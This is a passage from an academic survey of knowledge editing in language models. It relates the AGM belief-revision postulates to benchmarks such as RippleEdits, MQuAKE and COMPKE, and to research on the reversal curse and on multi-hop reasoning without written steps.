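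The fourth step is the most doubtful. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF rewards what human raters believe to be true. Fine-tuning also doesn't cancel the earlier aim of modelling contradictory text, so a fine-tuned model may be subject to two conflicting standards.

Hofweber and colleagues also hold that norms for changing beliefs, such as Bayesian updating, do not yet apply to these models. It is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, and an edit is a change made from outside, not the model's response to a reason. But the norms for beliefs at a single time still apply, however the model reached its new state.

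Of AGM theory's requirements, this argument clearly supports only consistency as a standard for the model itself, and a tester can check consistency on the edited model alone. Success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality are norms for changing beliefs, because they concern how the new beliefs relate to the request or to the earlier beliefs. Closure applies to beliefs at a single time, but the aim of truth does not clearly require it, because an agent can fail to draw a conclusion without believing anything false.

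### Conditions for an internal state to count as belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, partly because the usual ways of eliciting honest credences from people, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, give a language model no incentive. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: On questions that the model should be able to answer, the state should mostly represent true statements as true. One type of probe was over 80 percent accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when the researchers added negated statements, so it had probably detected something other than truth.
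- Coherence: The represented beliefs should be roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". Coherence is not enough by itself, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also pass.
- Uniformity: The same way of decoding the state should work for every subject. There is some evidence against this, since the direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negated sentences.
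- Use: The model should rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter the state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

They leave open whether to add a condition on how beliefs change, and they hesitate to deny that a model has beliefs just because its beliefs before and after a change of weights do not fit together. A model could therefore meet all four conditions before and after an edit that replaced most of its beliefs for no reason. A tester would need something like the AGM postulates to judge the revision, because the four conditions test only whether the model has beliefs to revise.

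However, coherence makes failures harder to interpret, because an edited model that contradicts itself badly enough may no longer have any beliefs on the subject. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, so attributing beliefs already requires some standard of rationality. A tester therefore cannot identify the model's beliefs first and judge their rationality afterwards.

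### Whether one belief can explain many answers

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile and should be grounded in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide a behavioural test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields and asked for 16 different responses to each case. In the game Werewolf, for example, a model had to judge whether a player was secretly the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet.

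The researchers then tried to explain all 16 responses by one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

where P is the probability of a "yes" and α and β are constants for that prompt. The condition on β means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

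These results count against the claim that capable models have no stable view of anything. But they concern judgments about cases described in a prompt, not facts stored in weights, and the prompts did not encourage the models to imitate different authors. The beliefs also depended partly on the individual conversation. When two of the models reasoned before answering, the line of reasoning they happened to follow explained about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case.

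A tester could use the same method on edited facts. If one new value of z predicted the model's responses to every prompt after an edit, this would suggest the edit had changed a belief. If the model's answer to the direct question fitted one value and its practical decisions fitted another, the edit would probably have changed only that answer.

### Why an edit may fail to spread

Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons why an edit does not change the other answers it should. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating its training data instead of trying to be consistent. They consider these hard to tell apart, but each should produce different results if a tester also examines the model before the edit.

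| Cause | Unedited model, questions in one context | Unedited model, contexts suggesting different authors | A similar model trained only on consistent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing method | Consistent | Consistent | Edits still fail to spread |
| General incoherence | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Still inconsistent |
| Imitation of data | Mostly consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The last column follows a proposal by Hofweber and colleagues to train models on artificial text with a known degree of inconsistency. Such training is feasible only for fairly small models, but the other comparisons work with any model.

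The edited model's errors can also help show why an edit failed. Suppose an edit changes Wyatt's father from Xavier to Daniel. If the edit reached only some simulated authors, the model should name Daniel and draw the right conclusions in some contexts, and name Xavier and draw the old conclusions in others. If it names Daniel but counts Xavier's parents as Wyatt's grandparents in the same context, imitation is a poor explanation. The fault then lies with the editing method if the unedited model handled such inferences well, and otherwise may lie with the model, though these causes can occur together.

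Existing results point to the editing method as a cause of failure in at least some cases. AlphaEdit mostly failed to get a model to use false facts in related tasks, but training the same model on synthetic documents succeeded, so the model's own limits cannot explain AlphaEdit's failure. However, the models in *AGM-Bench* gave up unrelated beliefs even when they revised premises in a prompt, so the editing method may not be the only cause when an edit damages unrelated beliefs.

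### The postulates as a design specification

Even if language models believe nothing, a designer can use the postulates to specify how a system should respond to a correction. Database users already want updates to be accurate and free of contradictions, without supposing that the database believes its entries. Postulates also exist for editing classifiers, and applying them to a loan-approval program doesn't require thinking that the program has beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) considers using rationality in a similar way, to evaluate and regularize language models. It cites evidence that the models often violate standard axioms of rational preference, but less often when they reason at greater length.

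However, a designer has no reason to accept all the postulates as a set, because the usual arguments for them are about rational agents. Each postulate has to help the system do something it is meant to do.

| Postulate | Would a designer want it? |
|---|---|
| Success | Yes for the developer's own corrections, but not for false claims by untrustworthy users |
| Consistency | Yes for what the system asserts itself, but not for what it writes in other people's voices |
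| Extensionality | Yes, since the wording of a correction should not matter |
| Inclusion and vacuity | Yes, to prevent side effects when a new fact contradicts nothing |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Perhaps, to make combined and successive edits agree |
| Closure | Only for consequences that users are likely to need |
| Recovery | Yes for an "undo" function, but not for erasing private data |

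Full closure takes too much computation to require, and a database can derive a consequence on request rather than store it in advance. For private data, the designer would want the success postulate for contraction. That postulate makes sense as a requirement on stored information whether or not the system believes any of it.

Treating the postulates as a specification also means that a test can show only whether an edited model meets them. If the model still gives the old answer in some contexts, it fails the specification, and the developer has a defect to fix. The test cannot show whether the model still believes the old answer, because the specification is for a system without beliefs.

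## Do the consequences of an edit follow?

If an edit changes Wyatt's father from Xavier to Daniel, the model should start counting Daniel's mother as Wyatt's grandmother and stop counting Xavier's mother. It can do one without the other. A model might stop naming Xavier's mother but have no other answer, or it might name Daniel's mother in one context and Xavier's in another. Benchmarks for ripple effects mostly test whether a model has gained the new consequence. Losing the old one is better evidence that the model has given up a belief, but few studies measure it.

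### One edit followed through RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the idea of ripple effects in knowledge editing and a benchmark called RippleEdits. They built 4,000 edits from Wikidata facts. Half add facts that Wikidata had only recently recorded, and the other half attach false answers to established facts. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions about facts at most two links away. The questions fall under six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

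| Criterion | What the tester asks after the edit | Expected result | Nearest AGM postulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | Closure |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession now counts | Closure |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them, because Prince founded the label | Closure |
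| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name | Closure, with a resemblance to extensionality |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson | Vacuity |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before | Vacuity |

The answers to the closure questions follow from the new fact and the model's other beliefs. When an edit adds a sibling, preservation and relation specificity correspond to vacuity, because the new fact contradicts nothing the model believed. When an edit replaces an answer, vacuity no longer applies, and relation specificity is closer to the relevance postulate for belief bases, which forbids giving up beliefs needlessly.

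None of the criteria tests consistency. Every question has an answer that should be true after the edit, and the model passes if that answer appears anywhere in its response, which can be up to 20 tokens long. A model that gave both the old and new answers would therefore pass.

The Prince example also shows that an invented edit can have more than one rational response. Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same. But one of the rules they describe for logical generalization is that siblings have the same mother, which would give Prince the mother of Nicholas Carminowe. A rational agent could change its mind about either man's mother, or conclude that they are half-brothers. The AGM postulates allow all three responses, so a benchmark that accepts only one tests for a particular selection function as well as for rationality.

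### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which is the editor network of Mitchell and colleagues. They compared these with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows average accuracy over the six criteria for edits to randomly chosen facts.

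| Model | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 82.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 58.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Not tested (weights not public) | 90.3 |

Across all models and sets of facts, the methods that change weights averaged between 38 and 66. They did well on subject aliasing, where accuracy never fell below 86.8, and much worse on logical generalization. ROME scored 53.8 on logical generalization when it edited random facts in GPT-J, but only 5.5 when it edited facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. GPT-3 also did poorly on logical generalization, scoring 31.0 on popular subjects with the new fact in its prompt, and it often declined to answer these questions.

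A model can score low because it never draws the inference in question, whether or not the fact is edited. The prompts that state the new fact control for this. LLaMA could evidently draw many of these inferences when it read the new fact, so much of the failure came from how ROME stored it. The questions were not identical, because each method had its own set of successful edits, but that is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap.

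The method with the best scores on RippleEdits supplies the new fact in a prompt and leaves the original fact in the weights. A high score therefore cannot show that an edited model has given up a stored belief.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer 20.5 percent of the time, answered with something like "unknown" 45 percent of the time, and otherwise gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. A model that answers "unknown" violates closure because it has not gained the new consequence, but it has stopped giving the old one. The 20.5 percent may understate how often old consequences survived, because the sample may have included questions whose answers should not have changed, and the model could not have failed those by giving the old answer.

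Wikidata is a questionable guide to what an edited model should conclude, because it can be incomplete or out of date. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "mother", so the benchmark covers few consequences that are likely but not certain. They checked 200 test questions and found all of them sound, meaning that the answer was the right kind of thing, such as a person and not a city for someone's sibling, but not necessarily that it followed from the edit. The filter that keeps only questions the model could already answer reduces the problem by removing cases where the model lacked the other facts it needed.

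### Questions that combine several facts

A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts in which the answer to one step is the subject of the next. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" After an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the answer should change from Johnson's wife to Sunak's. The benchmark has 1,868 cases based on changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, and 9,218 cases with invented edits, of which the experiments used 3,000. The chains contain two to four facts, and up to four may change. Each case has three wordings of the question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

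Zhong and colleagues also proposed a method, MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory. The model splits a question into smaller ones and answers each in turn. After each answer, the system retrieves the most similar edit from memory, and the model changes its answer if the two conflict. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that GPT-J answered correctly when the researchers made the edits for one case at a time. For the unedited model, the original answers count as correct.

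| Method | Invented edits, direct answer | Invented edits, step by step | Real changes, direct answer | Real changes, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MEND | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| MeLLo | – | 38.9 | – | 85.9 |

After MEMIT, the model could state 96.2 percent of the invented facts and all of the real ones when asked directly. It therefore failed the longer questions because it did not use the new facts.

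A score of 7 percent should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5 percent rather than with 100 percent. Zhong and colleagues had selected chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, yet before any edit it combined them correctly less than half the time. The methods that changed weights did badly even against this lower standard. MeLLo is a less clean control than the "Imagine that" prompt because it also leads the model through the question.

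Some of the invented edits are very strange, but this cannot explain the low scores in general, because ROME and MEMIT did even worse on real changes, such as a new prime minister. One invented edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The tester then asks in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based, and the expected answer is Beijing. That answer assumes that the university still employs Watt, who died in 1819, so a different answer might be reasonable.

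Making many edits at once lowered the scores further. When the memory held the edits for all 3,000 cases with invented facts, MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-J fell to 14.2 percent and MEMIT's to 5.4 percent. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo's accuracy fell from 52.1 to 30.9 percent.

### Losing the old consequences

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) separately measured the probabilities of three answers to each multi-hop question: the old answer, the correct new answer, and the name or thing the edit had inserted. For example, after an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The inserted name, "Steve Jobs", makes no sense as an answer. The table gives average results for GPT-J.

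| Method | Old answer | Correct new answer | Edited-in name | Questions on which the new answer was more probable than the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 31% |
| MEND | 12.2% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 35% |
| ROME | 3.7% | 18.0% | 41.0% | 81% |
| MEMIT | 5.8% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 76% |
| ROME with added constraints | 6.4% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 77% |

ROME made the old answer much less probable, but the new answer was still much less likely than the nonsensical one. The edit would therefore fail a benchmark that scored only the new answer and pass one that scored only the old answer, although the model had often learned little more than to output "Steve Jobs" whenever a question mentioned the founder of Microsoft.

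Part of the old answer's decline came from this intrusion, since probabilities must add up to 1. If the edited-in name had taken probability from all other answers in proportion, the old answer would have fallen from 12.6 percent to about 7.5 percent. It fell to 3.7 percent, so ROME seems to have weakened the old answer as well. The last row of the table supports both conclusions. It shows a version in which Zhang, Ye and colleagues constrained the edit so that the model would process the new fact as if it had read it in a prompt. The edited-in name then appeared far less often, and the old answer recovered somewhat but stayed well below its original level.

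MEND left all the answers almost unchanged. It also did poorly on paraphrases of the edited fact, so the model probably failed to accept the new fact, rather than accepting it and keeping the consequences of the old one.

A different group examined whether old consequences survive because the replaced fact does. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, edited GPT-J with ROME and then measured how strongly it still favoured the old answer to the direct question. Let D be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let Dₒ be the score of the old answer. Their measure of what remains is

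Retain Score = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

When this score was higher, the model gave the old answer to MQuAKE questions more often and the correct new answer less often. So an edit can correct the model's answer to the direct question and still leave enough of the old fact to affect its reasoning.

This correlation alone does not prove that the old fact caused the errors. Facts that the model knew best may leave stronger traces, but the model may also have memorized their consequences better. But Zhang, Fang and colleagues then changed the editing method so that, while adding the new fact, it penalizes the old answer whenever that answer ranks among the model's top k candidates. This substantially improved answers to multi-hop questions on both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The method resembles the Levi identity, in which an agent gives up the old belief before accepting the new one, although lowering an answer's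 score may only suppress the belief.

After an edit, a model should keep any old consequence that its other beliefs still support. If it also believes that Camila gave birth to Wyatt, it should still count him as her child, whoever his father is. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* tests whether models can tell which consequences to keep and which to drop, using premises in a prompt. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The tester then withdraws the statement that candidate B has priority. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice.

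The ten open-weight models in the study all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 percent of cases where the choice should change, but only 46.7 percent of cases where it should stay the same. They often dropped a conclusion after losing one support for it, even though another remained. A test that scored only the loss of old consequences would have rated them highly. A test of an edited model therefore needs to cover consequences that have independent support as well as those that depended on the replaced fact.

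Researchers can also test whether the replaced fact can still be deduced from other facts, as *ThinkEval* (2025) does. Wang and colleagues contrast working forward from an edited fact to its consequences with working back from an unlearned fact to the facts that support it.

### Benchmarks and methods since 2025

Each MQuAKE question has a single answer, and the edits only replace one answer with another. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, wrote 11,924 questions that may have several answers, with edits that add and delete answers. For example, the film *Christine* was shot in Los Angeles, and an edit adds San Francisco and New York. The tester then asks which cities were used to film both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights*. Because *Pacific Heights* was shot in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the right answer changes from Los Angeles to both cities.

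The table shows accuracy with one edit at a time and with 3,000 edits at once. PokeMQA is a later method that, like MeLLo, keeps edits in an external memory.

| Model | MEMIT | MeLLo | PokeMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 → 2.0 | 15.6 → 10.8 | 13.5 → 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19.1 → 17.1 | 16.0 → 11.6 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 47.1 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 21.2 |
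| GPT-4o mini | – | 23.6 → 20.5 | 39.5 → 31.7 |

External memory worked best with the more capable models, which could follow instructions for splitting up a question. Changing the weights could score higher on small models, but Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to models repeating the edited-in answers whether or not they fitted the question. After one edit, a model had to name the schools two people had both attended. The right answer was the Wharton School, but the model also listed the University of Cambridge, which only one of them had attended according to the edit. It still received credit for a correct new answer.

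COMPKE's accuracy score also doesn't penalize a model for giving answers that the edit should have removed. It averages the share of newly correct answers that the model gives and the share of unchanged answers that it keeps. Suppose an edit changes a company's managers from John, Smith and Dave to Smith, Eden and Keyes. A model that listed all five would score 100 percent, although it had not given up its beliefs about John and Dave. Adding a score for the share of removed answers that the model still gives would fix this.

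Newer methods try to coordinate an edit with related facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, JNO, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. It plans the changes to related facts together and limits changes that would affect facts the model should keep. It also rejects an edit if the plan seems unlikely to produce the intended answers. They made 839 edits from RippleEdits in sequence, ten at a time. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

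| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

These numbers are difficult to compare with those from 2023, because Huang and colleagues counted every requested edit, including failures. They also gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one, so some of the tests may measure whether a model can recall a consequence it was given rather than infer it. In AGM terms, the developer is adding consequences to the belief base one by one. If the developer later reverses the main edit, those consequences may remain because they were added separately.

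In the same paper's tests on GPT-J, five methods correctly updated an average of 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but they also broke 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. With so much damage, the loss of an old consequence is weak evidence that the model gave it up because its support had gone. A tester has to compare that loss with the loss of facts unrelated to the edit.

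The damage may also extend further than these tests can detect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits can disturb facts far beyond the one or two links that RippleEdits covers. To help predict which facts an edit will affect, it measured how closely a model's internal states connect 11,427 facts.

Scoring only successful edits, as Cohen and colleagues did, also makes scores hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Of the 100 edits made under each condition, between 18 and 99 passed the initial check, so the scores for different conditions describe very different sets of edits. The paper warns against comparing them directly. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could appear to handle ripple effects better than one that succeeds on nearly all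 edits.

### Models that reason before answering

In the MQuAKE experiments, letting GPT-J reason step by step raised ROME's score on invented edits from 7.4 to 19.9 percent. This suggests that some new facts were available to the model but were not used when it had to answer at once. In the retraction study, written reasoning also raised accuracy on the task about candidates, from 46.7 to 74.5 percent, when the choice should stay the same. Accuracy barely changed when the choice should change.

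Some newer editing methods train models to reason with edited facts. *Reason-KE++* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward sound intermediate steps, and it scored about 5 percent higher on average than its predecessor, which learned from worked examples. Most of the methods it was compared with did much worse when the prompt also contained irrelevant facts. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) places edited facts at different points in a reasoning chain and asks the model to think step by step. It scores the final answer and checks whether the model states the right fact at every step, much as *PokeMQA* (2023) did.

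Checking each step of a model's reasoning makes a failure much easier to interpret. Suppose the edited model names Xavier's mother as Wyatt's grandmother. If its reasoning includes "Wyatt's father is Xavier", it is still using the old fact. If it says that Daniel is the father but still names Xavier's mother, it may hold the old consequence as a separate belief, or it may have reasoned badly. For models that answer without writing out their reasoning, a tester can ask about each fact in a separate question, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* does.

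There is evidence that models hold some consequences separately from the facts that imply them. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found that unedited models could answer some multi-hop questions without relying on the single facts involved, and suggests that they had memorized the answers. Most editing methods lowered performance on these questions. An edit to one fact would probably not change a memorized consequence, just as deleting f from a belief base does not remove c if the agent holds c separately.

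Supplying new facts in a prompt can also disrupt a model's reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the steps that models planned before and after an edit. Changing one fact should usually leave the plan the same, so the similarity between the two plans should be close to 1, but none of the methods tested exceeded 0.65. A wrong final answer may therefore come from a changed plan even when the model has accepted the new fact.

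### Which verdicts hold up

There is strong evidence that ROME and MEMIT often fail to carry an edit through to its consequences in the models tested. This happens with real changes as well as invented ones, and LLaMA did much better on similar questions when the new fact was in its prompt. Not every way of changing weights has this problem, since training on synthetic documents made a model use false facts in tasks only distantly related to those facts.

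The evidence also comes from old or small models. The largest model whose weights Cheng and colleagues or Huang and colleagues edited has eight billion parameters, and *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) still used GPT-J, a model from 2021. A more capable model might make better use of an edited fact, especially if it can reason before answering.

Findings that an edit damaged other knowledge are also fairly reliable, because a model that could name someone's birthplace before an unrelated edit should still be able to name it afterwards. Testing this does not require the model to infer anything or the tester to decide what an imaginary world would be like. The exceptions are facts that might depend on the edit, such as who Prince's mother is. Small differences in rank between methods are much less reliable, since they can depend on which edits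 a study counts, whether it supplies related facts, and how many wordings of a question a model is allowed to get wrong.

A high score on these benchmarks does not show that a model has given up the replaced fact, because RippleEdits and COMPKE would both accept some answers that include the old consequence, and prompting scores well without removing anything. But if an edited model repeatedly answers with an old consequence, has no other support for it, and includes the replaced fact in its reasoning towards that answer, the edit has not removed the old belief.

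## Are a model's beliefs closed under inference?

AGM theory requires an agent's beliefs to be closed under inference, which means the agent believes everything that follows from them. But language models miss consequences even of facts that nobody has edited, so an edited model may miss a consequence even if the edit succeeded. A tester needs to know how close unedited models come to closure before blaming the edit.

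### Commitments, derivations and immediate answers

No finite agent can satisfy closure in full. Three yes-or-no facts, such as h, f and c in the family example, allow eight possible worlds. A sentence can be true in any subset of those worlds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sentences with different meanings, and closure requires an agent that knows all three facts to believe half of them. Ten facts allow 1,024 worlds and 2¹⁰²⁴ such sentences, a number with 309 digits. In first-order logic, which can express statements about everyone or someone, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it follows from given premises.

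Closure is more plausible for an agent's commitments, as Isaac Levi proposed. An agent that believes h, f and r is committed to their consequence c even if it has never considered c. It might still fail to derive c even with time to reason, or be able to answer with c only after reasoning.

A model's commitments are closed under inference by definition, so asking it about consequences cannot show whether they are closed. The tester has to work out the commitments by applying rules to the facts the model holds, as in Wu and colleagues' test of deep unlearning. Questions test whether the model can derive a consequence if it may reason before answering, and whether it can answer immediately if it may not.

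### Reversing a fact

If Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Xavier has a child named Wyatt. Early language models often missed consequences of this kind. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest model correctly answered 50 percent of questions that gave the name and none that gave the description. For questions that gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. When the description came first in training, the model correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions in that order and 0.1 percent in reverse. Yet models could reverse a statement given in the prompt.

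The same study tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. The model named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order of the names appeared in the training data.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces reversal failures to word order. In its controlled experiments, models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions, so they had not misunderstood inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in one direction leaves the weights that would store the other direction at zero, so the model has no preference among the possible answers.

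A tester also has to choose the right inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "Wyatt's father is Xavier" does not imply that Xavier's father is Wyatt.

Newer models do much better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it after reading the preceding text in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts without reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with reasoning.

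GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, and nine did better on it. So the models had usually learned the connection but could not always retrieve it. A tester who asks only open questions could therefore conclude that a consequence of the old belief is gone when the model would still pick it from a list.

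*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit can also change a fact in one direction and leave the reverse unchanged. In AGM terms, the model then behaves as if its belief base contained the two directions as separate sentences, although each implies the other.

### Combining facts without written reasoning

A two-hop question is a multi-hop question with two steps. A model that has to answer at once must do both steps internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a correct answer may not be evidence of reasoning. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might say "the United States" only because her name often appears near it. They therefore excluded questions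 whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. This early result matters for editing because edits also add facts after ordinary training, so combining two edits is a harder test than combining one edit with a fact the model already knew.

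Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. For example, a model had to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The questions combine facts that seldom appear together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The table shows the results when the models had to answer immediately, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question.

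| Model | Two facts, without and with filler | Three facts, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-fact questions. Gemini's results are slightly uncertain because its reasoning cannot be switched off directly. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

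Different readings of closure can give very different results for the same model, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly, so it was committed to almost all the right answers to the two-fact questions. It derived 96.8 percent of those answers when it could reason, but when it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31 percent right.

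The gap has since narrowed. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer questions with four or five steps without written reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare. It estimates two or three steps for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of the tasks models can do without written reasoning, measured by how long people take, has roughly doubled every year since 2019. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics and coding.

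Small models are still poor at two-hop inference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests it with a prompt that gives three people's birth years, pairs each of them with another person born in the same year, and asks for the birth year of one of the second group. Guessing among the three years would succeed a third of the time. Of the models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, only the standard transformers reached about 50 percent, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. Every model scored at least 99.1 percent when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly. Many editing experiments use models of about this size, so a model's failure to infer a two-hop consequence of an edit is weak evidence that the edit was bad, unless the researchers also tested such inferences from unedited facts.

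### Paraphrase, negation and conjunction

Current models are much closer to closure under paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. In 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, they found no significant effect of wording.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result on negation. The paper tested the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model judged both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs. Newer reasoning models are more coherent, at least within a conversation, where the probabilities they state generally obey the basic laws of probability.

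To assert "p and q", a model has to recall two facts, but it can recall each one independently. Greenblatt tested something similar by asking models for the sum of two numbers, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades. When they answered immediately, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent, far better than on questions where they needed one fact to find the next. A single score for closure would hide this difference, so testers need to measure a separate success rate for each kind of inference.

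### Training models to draw consequences

If models miss consequences, developers can try to train the consequences in. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. The models became much better at reversing facts.

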